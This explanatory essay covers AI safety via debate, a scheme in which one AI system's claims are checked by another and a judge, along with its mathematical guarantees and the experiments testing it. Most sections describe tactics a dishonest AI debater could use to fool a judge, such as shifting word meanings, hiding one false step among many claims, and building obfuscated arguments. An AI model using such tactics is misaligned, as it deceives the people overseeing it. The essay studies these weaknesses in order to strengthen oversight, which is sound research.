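Faulty questions are harder to handle. A debater who calls a task flawed may be right, as with many tasks in BigCodeBench. The referee could withdraw such tasks, but a side that expects to lose would always prefer a withdrawal to a defeat, and would report every question it found difficult unless rejected reports carried a large enough penalty. When Kenton and colleagues allowed a third outcome, a draw, in preliminary runs, debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

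## Does it help to judge one disputed claim at a time?

Caps, penalties and referees all leave the judge with several arguments to assess, but in recursive debate the judge rules on only one claim. A debater supports an answer with a few subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and the debater then has to support that subclaim with smaller ones. This continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins that last dispute wins the debate.

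Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with prime numbers. The honest debater says there are eight primes up to 20, and the dishonest debater says there are nine. The debate could run like this:

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Subclaims that support it | Subclaim the honest debater disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine primes up to 20 | Five up to 10, four from 11 to 20 | Five up to 10 |
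| 2 | Five primes up to 10 | Three up to 5, two from 6 to 10 | Two from 6 to 10 |

The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rules for the honest debater. Nobody has to count all the primes up to 20. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong too, and the honest debater knows which one.

The same method works for much larger counts. Irving and colleagues describe a version in which the debaters halve the range each round. If they disagree about the number of primes up to a trillion, about 40 halvings narrow the dispute to a single number. The judge adds two counts in each round and tests one number at the end.

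### Why extra claims stop helping

If a debater supports every claim with four subclaims, then after five rounds the full argument has 4^5 = 1,024 claims at the bottom. The judge sees only the 20 subclaims along the disputed path and rules on one of them. Adding a fifth subclaim to a round gives the opponent another possible target but no more to answer.

Judging one disputed claim at a time reverses the incentive in school debate, where 21 short points are useful because the other side has to answer them all. Irving and colleagues contrast school debate with their own game, in which a debater needs to expose only one flaw, even if the opponent made several arguments. They worry that judges may find this unintuitive. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one might still believe the moving one after the opponent has refuted the other.

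The rule also works poorly when several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, since refuting one of them shouldn't decide the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. The opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

Critics can't gain much by raising many objections either. Under Barnes and colleagues' 2019 rules, a debater could raise any number of objections within the character limit. The other side conceded or challenged each one, but only one challenged objection became the subject of the next round, even if the critic had raised fifteen. The researchers hadn't settled who should pick it, so they assumed the worst case, in which the dishonest debater chooses. An honest critic under that rule should raise only objections it can defend, because a careless objection may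 decide the debate.

A critic could also try raising a new objection each time one fails. Irving and colleagues prevent this in their example of a proof thousands of pages long by requiring the critic to name the *first* mistake. A critic who names Lemma 23.8 has accepted everything before it and can't later object to an earlier page.

### What the 2018 result proves

Irving and colleagues also worked out which problems this method could let a judge decide in theory. They modeled the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without a debate, this judge can confirm an answer only if it comes with a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even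 if the calculation takes exponentially long.

The proof treats the debate as a game in which each statement is a move and the judge checks only the final position. The debater on the correct side has a good reply to anything the other says. Every PSPACE problem can be written as such a game, including the problem of working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play.

The proof depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the honest side must know at every step which half of the range the opponent has miscounted. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

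### Rules added after debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested the method on people in 2019 and 2020. They used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water. The debaters understood the puzzles well, but the judges didn't. In the later experiments, people could judge only if they answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

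In the early free-text debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer. Structured rounds of claims and objections made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters found other tactics.

One dishonest tactic was to change the meaning of a word. In the iceberg puzzle, a dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The first step is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the second follows only if it means the ice and the air together. Because the judge rules on only one step, the debater can adopt whichever meaning makes that step true. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, since an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

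The researchers added cross-examination to address this. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which step is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. If the answer is "only the ice", the opponent disputes the overflow, and if it is "the ice and the air", the opponent disputes the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

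An earlier experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that such commitments help the honest side. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal six pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The honest side won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. This again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. People can't save copies of themselves, so the researchers proposed that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

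Debaters can also flood cross-examination. The 2019 rules let a debater ask the same question around ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest copy phrases its answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one bad answer in about 40% of cases. The judge should therefore see all the answers, or at least how many of them agree.

When a random draw decided who chose the next dispute, a dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question, so the debate never reached anything the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, that debater chooses the next dispute, and if both are, the system picks one of them at random.

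Barnes explained in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a judge who chose where to look next would be guessing, while the debaters know where the mistakes are. If a debater gets 1 point for winning and loses 0.02 for each choice, an honest debater who needs ten choices to reach a false claim still finishes with 0.8. A dishonest debater who makes ten choices against a correct argument loses 0.2 and finds no false claim.

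The last change was to how debaters' probabilities were scored. Suppose certain claims are true 98% of the time, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead used a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the outcome. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points relative to the honest one on the 98 true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

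These changes, along with an added question about whether the claims support the answer, gave the researchers a remedy for every tactic they had identified except one.

### When nobody can find the false step

All these rules assume that the honest debater knows which subclaim to dispute. Barnes found an exception when she argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was mistaken.

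A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall. The researchers didn't want to rely on that overall impression, because comparing two large arguments is hardest in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

The prime-counting debate fails in a similar way if the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose they know the correct total but have only estimates for most smaller ranges. The dishonest debater adds 1,000 to the total and spreads the excess evenly over the range. At each halving, both halves look equally plausible, so the honest debater has to guess. About half of the remaining errors fall in the half that nobody examines. After 20 halvings, the disputed range contains about 0.001 errors on average, so the last claim is almost certainly correct and the honest debater loses.

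These are obfuscated arguments, like the one about the prime factors of RSA-2048. The honest debater can show that this 617-digit number has prime factors without finding them, by using a primality test and proving that the test works. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater needs only two steps: there is no factor below X, and none from X up to the square root. The dishonest debater picks X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. (Barnes and Christiano's version has no upper limit in the second step. RSA-2048 has one prime factor on each side of its square root, so an honest debater could safely dispute whichever step includes all the numbers on one side. The difficulty would then return at a later split.)

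Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 ranges, and only one contains the factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the mathematics of debate, points out that the honest debater can only check every range. Even one range contains far too many numbers to test.

The example works only while RSA-2048 remains unfactored. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a 270-digit number, found in September with Claude's help. In late November, Paganini (2026) reported in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* that there was no public evidence that anyone had cracked RSA-2048. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If someone factors RSA-2048, an honest debater will be able to name the false step, but a dishonest one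 could switch to another hard problem.

### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano's second example uses only logic, and shows that a debater can hide a flaw this way in support of any false statement. Take the claim that there are nine primes up to 20. The dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement that neither side can check and that is as likely to be true as false, such as "a certain extremely distant digit of pi is even". The debater then makes two claims:

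1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, there are nine primes up to 20.

Together, claims 1 and 2 imply the false conclusion. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So only claim 2 is false if the digit is even, and only claim 1 is false if it is odd, but neither debater knows which claim is false.

When the opponent disputes one of these claims, the debater has to split it again. The new split must not introduce a falsehood if the disputed claim happens to be true. To defend a claim S, the debater picks another uncheckable statement B and argues that "if B, then S" and that "if (if B, then S), then S". These two subclaims imply S, and they behave as follows:

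| S | B | If B, then S | If (if B, then S), then S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true claim has only true subclaims, while a false claim has exactly one false subclaim. However often the debater repeats this, there is one false claim at the bottom. An honest debater who doesn't know the truth of any of the uncheckable statements can only guess which way to go:

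| Levels of splitting | Claims at the bottom | Chance that a random path ends at the false one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

The dishonest debater has to write only two claims per round, so ten rounds require 20 claims rather than all 1,024. One more round adds two claims and halves the chance of exposure. This is flooding by depth, where the opponent loses because of how many claims the argument could contain.

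The rules that deal with breadth don't help here, because every round stays short. A limit on the number of rounds would have to be very strict, since five rounds with four subclaims each already produce 1,024 claims at the bottom, but honest debaters also need several rounds. Deducting points for choosing the next dispute makes matters worse for the honest side. At 0.02 points a round, it would lose 0.2 points over ten rounds for a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

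A developer might instead impose an enormous penalty on any debater caught defending a false claim, but this requires an extremely reliable judge. If the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong, a debater with a perfect argument would lose and be penalized 1% of the time, and one with a single flaw among 1,024 claims about 1.1%.

### Why honest arguments look the same

A judge would probably notice that a digit of pi has nothing to do with counting primes. The RSA-2048 argument is suspicious too. The proof that a primality test works is fairly short, so the opponent should be able to find any mistake in it. Nobody would expect the honest debater to factor a 617-digit number so easily.

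In the physics puzzles, the judge had no such clue. Barnes and Christiano wrote dishonest arguments in which every subclaim sounded relevant and none of the early splits showed which side contained the mistake. The honest arguments were also long, and a single mistake in any of many places could have ruined them. One honest argument about icebergs already had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached something the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on a particular claim in that argument, because they hadn't thought enough about what evidence would be available.

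The remaining disagreements were also small. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

So the judge sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater presents a complicated argument and says that a flaw is unlikely. The other says there must be one but can't find it. Changing the burden of proof only changes which debater is at a disadvantage. Checking a few claims hardly helps either. If one claim in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random will find nothing wrong 98% of the time.

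Honest experts, like dishonest debaters, may give arguments that don't reflect how they reached their answers, so this mismatch doesn't reliably expose dishonesty. A physicist may know the answer from long experience with similar puzzles, but then have to construct a different, longer argument that a layperson can follow. The physicist may not be able to find a mistake in an argument of that kind.

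The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can do this. The team had written a number of such arguments and, on reading them over, found them convincing. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "not systematically". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that obfuscation emerges naturally and is a likely outcome in some settings. The logic example proves that such arguments exist, but these experiments didn't measure how often a trained debater would find convincing ones.

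### Can the honest side respond?

One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The researchers saw this as the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could justify the suspicion. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messy and another clean, but be unable to prove it to a judge. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument a bit fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she wouldn't know what a reasonable argument looked like.

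A language model could have the same difficulty with anything it has learned from patterns in its training data. To defend a rule of thumb, it might claim that the rule worked on each half of the data, and invite the opponent to dispute one of these two claims. But neither debater would remember how well the rule did on each half, so the opponent would again have to guess which claim to dispute.

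Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, in language the judge can follow. During the debate, each could quote the other's text and ask which sentence supports a given statement. The honest debater can then read the opponent's full argument and look for the mistake. The researchers agreed that this works and said it was close to how they would expect to run debates. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write out in full, which gives up the main attraction of the 2018 result.

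Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person needs 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one. Writing everything out takes a million steps. In a recursive debate, the system writes its own 1,000 steps, the opponent disputes one, and the system expands only that one, for a total of 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this saving disappears if an honest opponent doesn't know which step is wrong, because the opponent then has to expand them all to find it. That takes a million steps of work, even though the judge still checks only one.

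The same post explores a way to expose debaters who claim to know things they can't. Suppose a debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor in any of 1,024 ranges. The opponent secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the debater whether any of the ranges contains a prime factor of the product. If the copy says no, the opponent reveals the primes and proves it wrong.

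This trick requires test questions that look just like the real ones but have answers known only to the person who set them. For some problems, making such questions is as hard as solving them. The debater can also answer "I don't know" to the test question. That would count against it only if the judge knew that the test was no harder than the original, and the researchers say in their post that they don't know how to state that condition usefully.

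Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debate only when an opponent searching at random would have a fair chance of finding a flaw. Small arguments meet this condition. So do large arguments that stay correct unless many of their claims are false, and later protocols, such as the one by Li and colleagues, require arguments of this kind.

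## Can the rules reject arguments that one wrong step would overturn?

An opponent who can't find the false step in an argument may still be able to estimate how likely each step is to be false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate that uses such estimates, between a prover and an estimator. The prover answers a question and splits the answer into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim but doesn't have to identify a false one. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

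### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

The debate runs in these steps:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together (for example, that exactly one of them is false).
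4. A program uses those probabilities to draw a true or false value for each subclaim, and works out whether the main claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the main claim.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

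The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow each round by a factor ρ (rho), which the designers choose. If ρ is 4 and the debate has only one split, the judge's verdict is worth up to 1 point and the check on the split up to 1/4. The prover also gets 1/16 of a point if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

Suppose the claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of 20%. The prover says this is too low. If the estimator then tells the truth about the subclaims, the draw makes the main claim true, and the prover gains 0.2 (a quarter of the 80-point gap). To avoid this, the estimator must also understate the probabilities of the subclaims, so that they fit its first answer. How much it must understate them depends on the argument.

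An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. If ρ is 4, an estimator who wants the conclusion to be wrong 80% of the time must be off by at least 20 percentage points on some subclaim. The prover picks that subclaim, the judge confirms it, and the prover again gains 0.2. The lie reduces the estimator's loss on the opening draw by only 0.05.

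Suppose the claim is false, and the prover defends it with 100 steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the claim 0% and each step 99%, and adds that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by splitting the claim into steps. It can pick a step and say that 99% is too low, but it gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if the step is false, which averages to zero over many debates.

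| The claim and its argument | What the estimator does | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True, stable | Tells the truth | 0.0625 |
| True, stable | Puts the claim at 20% | At least 0.2125 |
| False, one hidden error in 100 steps | Puts the claim at 0%, each step at 99% | 0 |
| True, 100 steps that must all hold | Pretends that one step is false | 0.01 |

In the last row, the estimator falsely claims that a correct proof has an error somewhere. Lying benefits the estimator here because the proof is not stable. It loses 0.01 on the step the judge checks but saves 0.0625 on the opening draw. It also gives the same probabilities as in the row above, where they are justified.

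### What the proof guarantees

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that if an honest prover in this game can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points over *d* rounds of splitting, whatever the estimator does. The paper also proves that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can limit the prover's average to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover who can make stable arguments therefore scores highest by answering correctly.

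Only the first result needs stability. If a prover has no stable argument for its answer, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is correct. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell them from the truth. The proof starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability, and adjusts it whenever the prover could exploit a mistake. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can't exploit any mistakes that remain. But every adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but leaves open whether training would find one.

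The guarantee has other limits. It applies to averages over many questions, so the prover may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. The estimator's best strategy also depends on the prover's, so the paper recommends several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. The size of the estimator in the proof grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

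The theorem also guarantees correct answers on more than 95% of questions, with ρ at 4 and three rounds of splitting, only if all but about one question in 25,600 have solvable subclaims and stable arguments. These are worst-case bounds, and training might succeed under much looser conditions.

The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the definition of stability. The first version used conditional probabilities, where the estimate for each subclaim assumes an answer to the earlier ones, so its main theorem failed. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone.

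### Do honest debaters have stable arguments?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the first version on the AI Alignment Forum. In a comment, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but found the paper's title a bit misleading and didn't think the work should much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are.

The difficulty in Barnes's experiments was telling large honest arguments from large dishonest ones. A protocol can always avoid accepting dishonest arguments by rejecting any that might be obfuscated, but then it also rejects the honest ones. When Jacob Pfau, a researcher who defended the paper's importance, asked whether Barnes had already seen the problem this way, Barnes said yes and added that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. A proof in which every step must be correct can't meet the stability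 condition, nor can any other argument where small errors accumulate.

The problem could be minor in practice if dishonest debaters find it hard to construct convincing obfuscated arguments, or if honest debaters nearly always have a compact, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought counterexamples to the second condition were easy to find but perhaps rare, and that the debaters in the original experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Geoffrey Irving agreed with the criticism and said that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. He said he hoped to run more debates between people and build datasets that test for it.

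Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable version of an argument exists when enough independent evidence supports its basic claims. Their construction is a form of majority voting, so a few bad pieces of evidence can't change the result. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that reanalyse one hospital's records are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a judge who doesn't know the field may not notice that they share data.

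Another commenter asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar and that the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. The guarantee no longer holds against a much stronger prover.

These doubts matter beyond the theory of debate because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on this protocol to protect against obfuscated arguments. The paper outlines a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and its assumptions include stability and good human input.

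### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate, and the models learned almost nothing. The task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a given option was correct.

The prover and the estimator started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Two commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as the judge, which checked each final subclaim several times and took the majority verdict. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. After every iteration, the researchers updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning every fifth iteration.

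The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed it. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations.

A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

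Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that larger models alone wouldn't fix it. Their results don't establish this. A model that can't split a claim sensibly gives the estimator nothing useful to learn from, whatever the incentives. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, whereas the protocol rewards it for the prover's losses.

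Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they kept the debates shallow to save computing power. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the protocol resists flooding by depth, but it does show that the protocol isn't easy to train. They recommend training the estimator alone first, on a cleaned-up set of subclaims. They also recommend limiting the prover to fixed types of subclaim, such as a quotation that supports an answer.

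### Making a fragile argument lose at once

Li and colleagues replace the estimates with a simpler rule. The proposer still splits its answer into subclaims, but it loses immediately if its argument is too sensitive to error. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

Before the debate, everyone agrees on how the subclaims determine the conclusion. In the earlier example of 99 papers, the rule is a majority vote. The proposer says whether each subclaim is true, and these answers must produce its conclusion under the rule. The opponent then measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides one basic subclaim, and the proposer wins if it answered that subclaim correctly.

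The measure is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if the proposer's answers to all of them were reversed. Each sensitive block *B* gets a weight *w_B* of zero or more. For any one subclaim, the blocks that contain it may weigh at most 1 in total. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow:

ρ = maximum of Σ *w_B*, where for every subclaim *i* the blocks containing *i* satisfy Σ *w_B* ≤ 1

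ρ is the number of separate ways of overturning the conclusion, called blocks, that fit together without using any subclaim more than once, with fractions of a block allowed. The symbol is the same as before because a correct set of answers is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

Problems of this kind, which maximise a sum under linear limits, are called linear programs, and each has a paired problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here, the dual gives weights *t_i* to the subclaims instead of the blocks. It minimises the sum of these weights while requiring every sensitive block to contain a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum is again ρ.

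The opponent uses these weights to pick a subclaim at random, choosing subclaim *i* with probability *t_i*/ρ. If the conclusion is false, correcting all the proposer's wrong answers would change it, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to ρ. The opponent therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong.

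If the proposer says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, because reversing them removes the majority. If each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, every such block has a weight of 1, and the 66 papers together have a weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give the value as 4, which a two-thirds majority approaches as the number of papers grows.

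If the proposer names only 50 papers, any one of them is a sensitive block by itself. Each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Likewise, if a proof has *n* steps that must all hold, reversing any one step overturns the conclusion, so ρ is *n*.

| Argument | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 of 99 papers in favour | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 of 99 papers in favour | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 of 99 papers in favour | 11 | 5.5 |
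| 50 of 99 papers in favour | 1 | 50 |
| Proof with *n* steps that must all hold | 1 | *n* |

If the limit is 4, a proposer needs at least 66 papers, and one who names 60 loses before anyone checks any of them. A dishonest proposer can meet the limit by adding false papers, but each one gives the opponent another falsehood to find.

### How often the opponent finds the falsehood

To expose a false claim in a debate with *d* rounds of splitting, the opponent needs a hit in every round. Each hit has probability at least 1/ρ, so the opponent succeeds in a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. This bound holds for every individual question, whatever the proposer does.

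Suppose each claim has 99 subclaims, the limit on ρ is 4, and the debate is three levels deep. The full argument then ends in 99^3 = 970,299 basic subclaims. Each debate has at least a 1 in 4^3 = 64 chance of exposing a false answer. If the developer runs the debate 191 times and rejects the answer if it loses any of them, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 95% (1 − (63/64)^191). The judge rules on at most 191 of the 970,299 basic subclaims.

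The proposer has to do more work, because in every debate it answers 99 subclaims at each of the three levels, 297 in all. An honest proposer needs to know the correct answers, while the opponent only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. A proposer who secretly knows where the flaw is gains nothing, because the opponent chooses at random. In prover-estimator debate, a prover with the same knowledge could defeat a weaker estimator.

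The limit on ρ doesn't by itself rule out long chains. A proposer can split a 1,024-step proof in half, split each part in half again, and so on for ten levels. Each split has a ρ of only 2 and passes the test, but the chance of finding one false step is 1/2^10, or one in 1,024, which is no better than picking a step at random. Depth therefore needs its own limit. With ρ at most 4 and three levels, the longest proof that passes has 4^3 = 64 steps if every step must hold, and a debater who needs more steps loses.

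So developers have to decide how many debates they can run. Allowing a fourth level lengthens the longest possible proof from 64 steps to 256, and raises the number of debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a false answer from 191 to 766.

### Many reasons or a long chain?

Li and colleagues don't work out the case of a debater who gives many reasons, each sufficient alone, but the answer follows easily from their linear program. Suppose a proposer asserts fifteen such reasons. The conclusion is overturned only if all fifteen are false, so the only sensitive block contains all of them. That block's maximum weight is 1, so ρ is 1.

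If the conclusion is false, all fifteen reasons must be false, because any true one would have been enough to prove the conclusion. The opponent can therefore pick any of them and find a falsehood. Adding a sixteenth doesn't make the others harder to expose.

| Argument | False assertions if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sufficient reason | 1 | 100% |
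| 15 sufficient reasons | 15 | 100% |
| 15 steps that must all hold | At least 1 | At least 6.7% |
| 200 steps that must all hold | At least 1 | At least 0.5% |

The same calculation applies when a critic raises fifteen objections to a proof, each of which would be enough to reject it if true. If the proof is correct, every objection is false, and the proposer can choose any one of them to answer. Under the tournament rule that counts dropped arguments as conceded, the critic would win on the fourteen left unanswered.

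Raising many objections becomes harmless only if a debater loses the debate for a single false assertion. If the critic could lose one objection and go on to the next, the judge would have to consider all fifteen. The judge in the earlier example, who accepts one bad objection in ten, rejects a correct answer about 65% of the time after hearing ten bad objections. If that judge rules on only one objection, chosen at random, they reject the correct answer 10% of the time, however many the critic raises.

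A critic under this rule also has a reason to leave out weak objections. If it has found one real flaw but adds nine false complaints, a random check lands on a false one 90% of the time, and the critic loses a debate it should have won. If it raises only the real flaw, it wins whenever the judge recognises the flaw. The rule puts critics at a disadvantage when they have several honest suspicions but aren't certain of any, because they have to pick one.

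Each reason can also rest on a long chain of steps. A debater might assert fifteen sufficient reasons and support each with 200 steps. The first check is certain to find a false reason, but the next may have as little as a 1 in 200 chance of finding the false step. The test therefore has to apply at every level of an argument, even if the top level looks short.

### Could a better protocol do without the limit?

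Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better unless it uses more than the answers to individual questions. They combine the opponent and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole argument and can question the proposer freely, but can consult human judgment on at most *m* of the basic subclaims.

Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any such checker, another possible set of human judgments reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. The checker can be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases only if *m* is at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*. With ρ at 4 and three levels, 95% reliability requires at least 58 judgments. The protocol uses 191, about three times as many, and this ratio doesn't grow with depth.

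The proof treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. It also requires all the basic questions to be different, because a single answer would be enough if every step of a proof came down to the same question. Protocols that examine how a computation works can do better than this bound, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the code behind human judgment in the same way. They leave open whether weaker knowledge of how people judge would help.

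The bound counts consultations by the opponent and the judge together, so a person may not have to answer all 58 questions. An opponent that can predict human answers could answer most of them itself. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge needs to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. For a calculation with about a million elementary operations (2^20), one debater writes down the result of every operation and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the operation, then its result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. In this example the opponent knows where the mistake is, whereas Li and colleagues' bound applies when the opponent would have to search for it.

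Removing the second debater makes little difference. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, design protocols in which a single untrusted AI system proves its answer to a checker. They work if the answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgments behind it changes, because the checker can then test a sample. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the checker generally has to test them all. Chen and colleagues find an exception for judgments that follow a simple mathematical pattern, which a checker can exploit.

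### What honest debaters lose

Under a limit on sensitivity, a correct 200-step proof loses just as a false one does, because the opponent only has to show that a mistake would overturn the proof, even without suspecting one. Li and colleagues find this natural for arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgments, since people who are slightly unreliable on each of 200 steps shouldn't be confident in the result. That reasoning doesn't carry over to mathematics, where each step can be certain.

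*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Lean checks every step of a proof, so the proof's length is not a problem. Many important arguments fit neither category. The case for a software design or a legal conclusion can depend on a long chain of steps that no program can check.

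Honest debaters can also lose through small mistakes. Suppose a proposer correctly claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion and names 66, one of which turns out to be flawed. The other 65 are still more than enough to support the claim. But if the developer checks eleven papers at random and rejects the claim after one failure, the proposer loses about 15% of the time. The proposer could leave out every paper it has doubts about, but an argument that names fewer than 66 exceeds the limit of 4.

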